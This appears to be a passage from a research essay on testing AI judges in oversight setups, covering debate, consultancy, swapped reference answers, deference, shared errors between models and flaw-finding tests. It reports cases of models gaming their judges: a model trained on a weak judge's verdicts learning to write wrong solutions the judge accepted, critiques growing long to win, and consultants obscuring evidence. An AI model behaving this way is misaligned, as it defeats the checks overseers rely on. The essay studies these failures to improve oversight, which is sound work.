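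The finding about open consultancy rests on few consultant errors. The percentages imply that the consultant was mistaken on about 100 closed questions, 46 extractive ones and 37 with images. Even with the largest of these groups, there was a fair chance of missing a 10-point difference between how often judges followed correct consultants and how often they followed mistaken ones. The finding therefore shows that the judges deferred heavily, but it doesn't rule out that they did some evaluation.

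### What later experiments found

With a single consultant, people judge little better than language models do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing an AI system argue. With a consultant who was right half the time, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, while in debate it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. By the formula above, 60.0% means that people agreed with right consultants 20 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. But their initial opinions already agreed with right consultants about 23 points more often, so the arguments did not help them tell right consultants from wrong ones. Consultancy also tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right.

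Results were similar in the study of humans and weaker models, which used questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Human accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75% under consultancy and rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debate. The debate result is clear evidence of correction, but the consultancy result is hard to interpret because these participants started at chance. They would have scored about 50% by copying the consultant, by guessing or by ignoring everything they read. The percentages also imply only about 80 people, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way. Reporting how often participants sided with the consultant would have separated copying from the other two explanations.

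A judge that starts well above chance is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the same kind of question correctly before consultancy and 76.6% afterwards. A judge that always copied would have fallen to 50%. We'd expect the actual fall if Claude had copied the consultant on about 23% of questions and kept its own answer on the rest, although other mixtures of copying and correction would give the same result. Its accuracy also fell in debate, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change was not quite significant. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly in debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

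The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions that gave it either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of the well-informed version from 92% to 75% and raised that of the misinformed one from 11% to 21%. Both versions moved towards 50%, as copying would make them do, but the overall average only fell from 51.5% to 48%. A reader who saw only that average would think the consultant had almost no influence.

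*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with open consultancy, a fairer baseline. In both conditions, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. In debate, a critic can then agree or disagree. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often without rejecting many more right ones. When only the proposer argued, judges became more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

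The critic may have helped only by giving the judges a better source to copy. On the three pairings where it helped, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's own, as they would if the judges had copied it. The researchers also examined whether the judges checked the critic's claims, but accuracy alone can't settle that question. Randomising whether the critic is right could settle it, because a judge that copies would follow false criticism as readily as true criticism.

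Kenton and colleagues (2024) left open what would happen if the arguing models were trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, it accepted more and more wrong ones, and accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the true answers were the reward. The critic needed a word limit because in early runs without one, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem. This is a good reason to match the lengths of true and false witness answers.

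### Swapped reference answers

Other experiments give the judge a false reference answer instead of a false argument. Lee and colleagues covered all four cells of the randomised design by using an original and a swapped reference for each question, with a candidate answer that agreed with each. They scored judges by whether their verdicts agreed with the reference supplied, so a judge that only matched answers to the reference would score 100%.

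When the reference is false, one candidate repeats the falsehood and the other is right, so grading by the reference and grading by the truth give opposite verdicts on both. A score of 80% therefore means that 80% of verdicts agreed with the reference and 20% with the truth. The table gives this score for science questions and for PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, with separate columns for the random and plausible swaps described earlier.

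| Judge | Science, random | Science, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | 78.8% | 85.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.7% | 74.5% | 87.5% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% | 70.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Judges mostly graded by a plausible but false reference, and GPT-5 almost always did. Judges departed from the reference most on settled science and much less on facts that change quickly, where a model's memory is less reliable. They also departed from it more often when the false answer was a famous person than an obscure one.

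A score near 50% is ambiguous, because a judge that rejects every candidate under a false reference also scores 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% on science may therefore mean that it rejected right and wrong candidates alike. Llama-3.3-70B's 36.2% is too low for that explanation, and the judge must have accepted at least 28% of the wrong candidates. Lee and colleagues found that the errors were concentrated among candidates that repeated the false reference.

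These judges were told to grade by the reference, so GPT-5's scores show that it followed instructions but are little evidence of whether it could have caught the error. In oversight, the judge is told to decide whether the candidate answer is right, using the witness as an aid. A high rate of following the witness under that instruction would be more worrying. Ma and colleagues' experiment with altered notes is closer to this case, and many verdicts did reverse in it.

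*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tests how well models mark students' physics answers when given no solution, a correct solution or a deliberately false one. Every model marked less accurately with the false solution than with none. Some students with correct answers received almost no marks because their answers differed from the false solution. As with the string-matching rules described earlier, the ranking of answers was less affected than the accuracy of the marks. Gemini's marks correlated with the human ranking at 0.845 with no solution and 0.744 with a false one.

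A false source document can have a similar effect to a false answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) asked judges to list the errors in a text. A plausible but wrong document, matched in length, raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The paper also asked two models to answer questions directly. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was 20.4% with irrelevant material and 44.6% with none.

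The same study shows that a correct witness can mislead too. When judges checked news summaries against the original article, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision they had gained from the article. News stories have many acceptable summaries, so the randomised design works best on questions with a single right answer.

### Constructed errors and natural ones

A judge may spot errors assigned to a witness more easily than errors the witness makes by itself. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, when consultants argued for a wrong answer, judges were less accurate if the consultant had chosen the answer than if the researchers had assigned it. The researchers suggest that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average. A model may also argue more convincingly for an answer it would have given anyway. In either case, a test that uses only assigned errors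 will overstate how well the judge handles real ones.

The tester can reduce this problem by collecting natural errors on questions that the witness sometimes gets right. Kenton and colleagues similarly built one of their mathematics tasks by having a model write 32 programs to solve each problem, running them, and keeping one that gave the right result and one that didn't. If a tester uses two such solutions as the witness's true and false answers, the question stays fixed and neither answer is artificial. The method leaves out questions that the witness always gets wrong, which may be the most dangerous ones.

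A single false step also doesn't closely imitate a witness that is trying to win. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Training can produce similar behaviour without any instruction to deceive. In the debate-training experiment, the model that faced no critic learned to write wrong solutions that its judge accepted. A judge that catches 80% of edited errors might catch far fewer from a witness that has had thousands of attempts to find errors the judge misses.

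### Judges that expect a false witness

A witness that is wrong half the time is unlike most witnesses in use, and a judge that knows this should behave differently. Suppose a judge believes the witness is right 90% of the time, then finds an apparent flaw that is four times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. The odds that the witness is right fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%, so the judge should still accept the answer. If the judge knows the witness is right only half the time, the same flaw leaves a 20% chance that the answer is right, and the judge should reject it. A judge warned about false witnesses can therefore show an ability to evaluate answers that it would seldom act on in ordinary use.

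Evidence on wording suggests that such instructions matter, although none of it tests this warning directly. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o, using science questions with random swaps. Under the standard prompt, the model's score fell by 48.7 points when the reference was false. More direct instructions reduced the fall to 34.1 points, while asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a simpler judge prompt cut the benefit of debate for one pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3.

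The tester should run the experiment at least twice, once with a warning that the witness may be wrong and once with the exact prompt the judge will get in actual use. Human judges should be split into separate groups for the two versions, and each person should see few items, because people who repeatedly see false witnesses learn to expect them even without a warning. If only a warning makes the judge reject wrong answers that the witness shares, the judge can evaluate answers but cannot be relied on to do so. If it accepts them as often as shared correct answers in both versions, there is no sign that it can evaluate these answers.

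## Separating deference from the judge's own knowledge

A judge that already knows an answer can reject a witness's mistake without examining anything the witness says. If the judge gives its own answer whenever it has one and repeats the witness's answer the rest of the time, it can score higher than either the judge or the witness would alone. The judge has not checked the witness's work, but the higher score looks like successful oversight.

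### The answer-or-defer strategy

Suppose the judge knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions. The witness is right on a share $w_K$ of those and a share $w_U$ of the rest. A judge that answers or defers is right on everything it knows and has the witness's accuracy elsewhere, so its overall accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,w_U.$$

The witness alone scores $k\,w_K + (1-k)\,w_U$. The strategy beats this by $k(1-w_K)$, the share of all questions that the judge knows and the witness gets wrong. It also beats the unaided judge, which has to guess when it doesn't know, as long as the witness does better than guessing on those questions.

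Suppose each question has four options. The judge knows the answer to 40% of the questions, and the witness is right on 80% of those and 70% of the others.

| | Questions the judge knows (40%) | Other questions (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100% | 25% | 55% |
| Witness alone | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Answer or defer | 100% | 70% | 82% |

The judge gains 27 points from the witness and beats it by 8 without checking a single step.

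The tests described so far don't expose this strategy. The judge follows the witness every time the witness is right, but only 69% of the time when it is wrong, so the copying null fails by 31 points. Randomising the witness's answer doesn't help. If the judge scores candidate answers in the same way, using its own knowledge on 40% of the questions and checking for a match with the witness's answer on the rest, the randomised design gives a truth effect of 40 points. The judge does evaluate answers, but only on the questions where it didn't need the witness.

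The judge's lead shrinks as the witness improves. If the witness were right on 98% of the questions the judge knows, the lead would fall from 8 points to 0.8. Harder questions also shrink the lead because the judge knows fewer of the answers. An experiment with easy questions and a mediocre witness can therefore give a promising result that disappears with harder questions and better witnesses, where oversight matters most.

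The strategy also requires the judge to recognise what it knows. If it is confidently wrong about a further 10% of the questions and uses its own answers there instead of the witness's, its accuracy drops from 82% to 75%, only one point above the witness's accuracy.

### The reanalysis of an earlier success

*Confirmation bias* (AAAI 2026) argues that this strategy probably explains some of Bowman and colleagues' results. They had suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the chat assistant helped participants beat both the assistant and their own unaided scores.

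The reanalysis uses the transcripts of those conversations. On MMLU, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.60 when they ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people who had reset the conversation at least once also did worse. The same patterns appeared in a replication that Bowman and colleagues had run with a stronger model.

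We would expect this if people answered at once when they knew the answer and accepted the assistant's answer without much discussion when they didn't. But the evidence is indirect. People probably ask more about questions they find difficult, so long conversations could end in wrong answers more often even if the questioning helped. The transcripts don't record what each person knew beforehand, and the paper claims only that the strategy may explain some of the gains.

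The other task, QuALITY, showed no significant relationship between conversation length and accuracy. Its questions are about long stories, and participants had five minutes, which is not enough to read a whole story. Prior knowledge would have helped little there, which fits the explanation for MMLU. However, people also beat the assistant on QuALITY, so something else must have helped them. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* suggests that people and models may have complementary skills on that task.

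### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

The researchers then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know. For the first, they recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, questioned the model freely, and then revised their estimates. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

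Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by copying the model's answer every time. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments produced no significant improvement in the planned tests. Telling half the participants about a possible bonus made no significant difference either.

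An answer-or-defer strategy would probably have hurt these people more than it helped them. Even when they said they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time, so deferring would usually have been better.

There were some signs of checking, though. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. Given their overall accuracy, this implies that they gave the model's original answer about 82% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information from the model. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both.

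Some of those 40 successes were probably lucky, since a person who stops trusting the model and picks between two options at random will be right half the time. The paper also warns that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, each of whom worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate and then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing only that it was right most of the time. They revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to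 help people check its answer.

The research questions didn't help. Final accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Among the 67 people in the first of two waves, the group with the questions did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Participants' research was supposed to expose errors in GPT-4's answers, but it made them more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence grew more when the answers were right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many participants treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One, who could not resolve a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

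Finding no contradiction supports an answer only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. That was often doubtful here. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%, almost the same as everyone else. The witness could still have influenced scores without changing the average, because following it would pull both weak and strong researchers towards its accuracy. The unassisted group's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answers but not its research questions. Two of the unassisted researchers, at 89.6% and 87.5%, outscored all 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the answers held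 good researchers back, but the possibility deserves a larger test.

The researchers limit their conclusions to the simple kinds of help they tried. They recommend comparing any new method with simply deferring to the model and checking whether its benefits last as the questions get harder.

### Sorting questions by what the judge can answer alone

To separate knowledge from deference, the tester first gives the judge every question several times without a witness. The judge should have the same tools and thinking time as in the main test. If its job is to assess candidate answers, it should also assess those answers without a witness, because a judge may recognise a right answer that it could not produce. The tester then sorts the questions by whether the judge gets them right alone and whether the witness is right.

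| Judge alone | Witness | Answer-or-defer judge | Judge that checks the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer | Right | Right | Right |
| Can answer | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Cannot answer | Right | Right | Usually right |
| Cannot answer | Wrong | Wrong | Sometimes right |

The last row is the informative one. It contains 18% of the questions in the earlier example, where the answer-or-defer judge scores 82% overall and gets every question in this row wrong. The third row is still needed for comparison, because a judge that rejected everything it didn't understand would also avoid the witness's errors. The tester should therefore test the copying null only on questions the judge cannot answer. Randomising the witness's answers to these questions makes all of them usable.

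The sorting is noisy, especially if the tester runs the judge only once. Suppose the judge answers half the questions correctly 80% of the time and guesses among four options on the rest. After one run, about 21% of the questions it missed will be ones it usually gets right. If the tester repeats all the questions it missed, still without a witness, the judge will answer about 37% of them correctly. A tester who expected it to get none right would attribute this chance improvement to the witness or to the judge's ability to check the witness.

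Five runs work much better. If the tester puts a question in the "cannot answer" group only when the judge is right in at most one of the five, the group will include about 1% of the questions that the judge usually gets right and 63% of those on which it guesses. The tester should set aside further unaided runs, not used for sorting, as the baseline for measuring the witness's effect.

These figures assume that separate guesses are independent, which is optimistic for a language model. A model that knows nothing about a question may still pick the same option every time. If there are only two options, it will then seem to know the answer to about half of the questions it is guessing on. Rewording the question and changing the order of the options can reveal some of these cases. Verdicts also vary when the witness is present, so extra runs are useful there too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM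 Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled repeated ratings from 12 judge models and found that the ratings were inconsistent from run to run.

The tester should also record which wrong answers the judge gives. A judge that gives a different wrong answer each time is probably guessing, while one that keeps giving the same wrong answer may hold a false belief. If the witness shares that belief, the judge will agree with the witness without deferring to it.

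Repeating a question doesn't work with people, so a tester can ask them for an answer and a confidence rating before showing them the witness, as both experiments in *Confirmation bias* did. However, the first experiment shows that a person's confidence may reveal little. A tester can also give the questions to a separate group without a witness. This measures how hard each question is for people like the judges, but not what any particular judge knows.

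### Grading answers to questions the judge cannot answer

Language models judge much less reliably when they can't answer the question themselves. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (*No Free Labels*, 2025) collected 160 questions from finance professionals and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Experts marked the answers, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the same answers, with and without a correct reference answer written by a person.

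The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (κ), when it marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
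| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it couldn't answer, and Phi 4 did barely better than chance. A human reference raised agreement on those questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. The pattern was similar when judges chose between a right answer and a wrong one. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its agreement rose from 0.30 without a reference to 0.83 with one. Agreement fell to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference.

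A model can also write the reference. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with human ones. But model-written references should be checked. The researchers reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

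Comparing results with and without a reference on the same questions is safer than comparing the two groups of questions. The questions a judge can't answer are probably harder, and the mix of right and wrong answers, which affects κ, may also differ between the groups. These differences could explain why GPT-4o with a human reference did better on the questions it couldn't answer than on those it could. The researchers also sorted the questions by a single answer from each judge, so some are probably in the wrong group. Such errors would normally shrink the measured difference between the groups, so the real difference may be larger.

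The human reference restores the judge's agreement with experts, but the judge may not be evaluating the answers, since it only has to match them to the reference. In Kumar and colleagues' test of 500 pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong items) was 0.645 without help and 0.919 with a reference answer. They call part of this advantage mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

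Newer judges also depend on reference answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts agreed with the computed truth 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Withholding the key mattered far more than the choice of judge. Even with the key, Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of wrong answers, so a weak judge may not reliably compare an answer with the key.

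Judges that don't know the answer tend to be lenient. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) first tested what judges knew about a task, then varied whether and where a reference answer appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, judges without a reference gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments on a smaller sample. The researchers recommend checking a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

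This leniency resembles deference to a witness. A judge with neither knowledge nor a reference has only the candidate's answer to go on, and may accept it for the same reason it would accept a witness's. A tester should therefore measure how often the judge accepts wrong candidate answers without a witness before attributing the judge's errors to the witness.

### Agreement without copying

Two models can agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same false fact or the same faulty method. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this kind of similarity with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

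Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. With $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ for the probabilities that the models give to option $o$, averaged over a set $D$ of questions,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

To calculate the expected agreement, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The formula assumes that unrelated models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If every question has $n$ options,

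$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as unrelated models would and 1 for models that always agree with complete confidence. Suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, unrelated models with the same accuracy would be expected to agree on 65%, so CAPA is 0.28. If each is right only 60% of the time, the expected agreement falls to 41% and CAPA rises to 0.57. The less accurate pair must share more of its mistakes to reach the same raw agreement.

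The researchers had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity, as measured by CAPA. Part of this effect is legitimate, because models that resemble a good judge are often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

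The control for accuracy is imperfect because it comes from the multiple-choice version, while the judges marked free-text answers. The study also shows only a correlation. But a judge that relies on its own answer will accept every mistake it shares, so shared errors would produce this bias even without a preference for familiar prose.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* demonstrates this by marking models against the answers of another model, the judge. The error in a candidate's score is the share of questions on which the judge and candidate make the same mistake, minus the share that only the candidate gets right. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

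The paper also measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong and neither has seen the other's answers. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. A Llama model and a related Llama vision model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

A judge and a witness from one family may therefore agree on a falsehood because they share training data or an earlier version of the same model. The judge's unaided runs help to separate this from copying. If the judge gives the witness's wrong answer at a blind rate $b$ without seeing it and at a rate $f$ afterwards, a rough estimate of the witness's influence is

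$$\frac{f-b}{1-b}.$$

Suppose the judge agrees with a wrong witness 90% of the time after seeing its answer. If the blind rate is 33%, the estimate is 85%. If the models are closely related and the blind rate is 85%, the estimate drops to 33%. The formula assumes that seeing the witness's answer never moves the judge away from it. The formula is almost useless for models as similar as the two Llamas, because copying can be detected in only 3% of their joint errors.

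A witness from another model family removes one source of resemblance to the judge, as with the mixed families in Qiu and colleagues' peer-prediction experiments. But family names are an unreliable guide to whether two models make the same errors. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly related among accurate frontier judges than in their main group of ten, even across companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, a significant difference disappeared once they accounted for shared errors.

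Similar overlap appears between LLMs and decision models, a different kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a decision model on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent errors. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels would produce the same pattern, so an official answer needs rechecking when several unrelated judges reject it.

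Shared errors also weaken the answer-or-defer strategy, because the judge's knowledge helps only where the witness is wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the witness is still right on 74% of all questions, but is now right on 95% of the questions the judge knows and 60% of the others. The judge's accuracy then falls from 82% to 76%.

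## What would show that a judge reasons

Suppose a judge beats the null judges and, on questions it can't answer alone, follows correct witnesses more often than mistaken ones. Copying, matching and prior knowledge can't explain that result, so the judge is evaluating answers. But it may be *reading cues* rather than checking the witness's argument. Reading cues means relying on features that tend to accompany true or false answers, such as hedging, length or style.

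For example, a witness might hedge in 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A judge that follows the witness unless it hedges will follow 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the witness is right 90% of the time, the answers the judge follows will be right about 95% of the time. That is useful, but the judge has not evaluated the content, and its method would fail if the witness learned to sound confident. Matching the length and tone of true and false answers removes only the cues the tester has thought of. The judge may still notice others, such as a slight awkwardness in arguments for false conclusions.

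### Removing the argument or the conclusion

A witness's message usually contains a conclusion and an argument for it. The tester can remove the argument and see how the judge responds to the conclusion alone. On questions the judge can't answer, a bare conclusion gives it nothing to check, so it should follow right and wrong witnesses about equally often. If the judge reasons, adding the argument should make it follow right witnesses more often than wrong ones.

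A judge's overall accuracy can improve even if an argument hasn't helped it evaluate answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge's error rate fell from 37% to 30% when it also read the proposer's defence of its solution. But the acceptance rates, calculated here from the published error rates, suggest that the defence didn't help it judge.

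| What the judge saw | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 65% | 40% |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 96% | 70% |
| Solution and full debate with a critic | 99% | 47% |

The defence raised the judge's acceptance rates for both right and wrong solutions by about 30 percentage points. Errors fell only because 61% of the solutions were right, so accepting more of both kinds led to fewer mistakes. Adding a critic doubled the gap between the two rates, from 26 points to 52.

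A wider gap is some evidence that the judge reasons, but a judge that relies on cues could also produce it, because a longer message contains more cues. The tester can add a version of the message that has the same conclusion, length and tone, but in which a decisive step doesn't support the conclusion. A judge that follows this version as readily as the sound one is responding to the presence of an argument rather than its content.

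The tester can also show the judge the witness's argument without its conclusion. In the earlier problem of counting the numbers divisible by 4 or by 6, the witness might say only that there are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6, and that some numbers are multiples of both. If the judge then accepts 20 and rejects 23 more reliably than it did unaided, it has gained something from the argument besides an answer to copy.

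A judge could simply complete the witness's argument and check whether the candidate answer matches the result. If the message includes "15 + 10 − 5", the judge only has to do the arithmetic. A false argument helps expose this, because a judge that mechanically completes "15 + 10 − 2" will accept 23. The tester could also supply a fact that bears on the candidate's working without stating an answer, such as that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The judge then has to work out that the candidate counted 12 twice. Finding that error is better evidence of reasoning, although a judge that has seen many similar corrections might recognise the pattern.

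### Asking the judge to find the false step

A cue may suggest that something is wrong with a solution, but it rarely identifies the mistake. The tester can introduce an error in one step, carry it through to the conclusion, and ask the judge to name the first false step and explain why it is wrong. In the false solution to the counting problem, the judge should identify the claim that only two numbers are on both lists, and ideally name a third number that is on both.

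Suppose a judge rejects 80% of flawed five-step solutions and names the step containing the error in 50% of all the flawed solutions. If it picked a step at random each time it rejected a solution, it would be right in only 16%. Even if the judge guessed whenever it hadn't found the error, it must have found the error in about 43%.

The test needs some unaltered solutions, because a judge that finds fault with everything will sometimes name a real error. It also needs correct steps that the tester has reworded, in case the judge can recognize edited sentences by their wording. The judge shouldn't see a correct solution, because it could then find the error by matching the two texts line by line instead of checking the reasoning.

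Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five datasets for tests of this kind, called *FindTheFlaws*. They point out that most oversight experiments record whether a judge rejects a flawed solution but not whether it identified the flaw. The datasets include 95 problems mainly from mathematics and science, 191 graduate-level science questions and 648 programming problems. They also include 319 medical questions, of which 222 have reliable labels, and 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, which experts reviewed sentence by sentence. Some of the errors are a model's own mistakes, while others were planted by a model and revised by experts.

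The researchers tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now well behind the best. On the graduate science questions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did, but it was much worse at identifying the error. On Lojban, all the models classified sentences about equally well, but o3-mini was clearly better than three of the others at explaining what was wrong. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it has found the mistake.

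People show the same gap. When programmers assessed arguments about whether a piece of code worked, 92% of their verdicts were right, but their account of a flawed argument's error matched the reference only 60% of the time. That rate fell to 26% for arguments that reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning. These rates are low partly because experts disagree about how to describe an error, so a tester should compare a judge's match rate with the rate at which experts agree, not with 100%. A language model decided whether two descriptions matched, which adds some noise.

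A model given both the correct and the flawed solution identified the same first error as the reference in 93% of the mathematics and science problems and 74% of the graduate science questions. Recchia and colleagues conclude that models miss some errors in a flawed solution that they can find when they also see the correct one.

Bad arguments for true conclusions are especially useful in this test because the judge can't use a wrong answer as a clue that a step is false. They also occur naturally. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that models often reached correct answers to mathematics problems through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems released in the previous few months. A judge that rejects such an argument has reasoned well, but a tester who scores only the final answer will mark the judge wrong.

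### Checking a critique or taking it as testimony

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues distinguish two ways a judge can treat a critique. The judge can take it as an opportunity to verify, and check the critic's point against the problem, or take it as testimony, and summarise it without checking. The study used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, and hidden tests or an exact target grid determined whether each solution was correct.

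The critic was a copy of the model that proposed the solution, and a weaker model was the judge. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong solutions. On the first pairing below, a judge that accepted everything would be about 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of about 0.42. The last column compares full debate with a version in which only the proposer argued.

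| Arguing model | Judge | Task | Solved alone (arguing model, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |

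The last two changes were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says. All five arguing models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this skill gap alone did not make a critic useful. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rebuttals.

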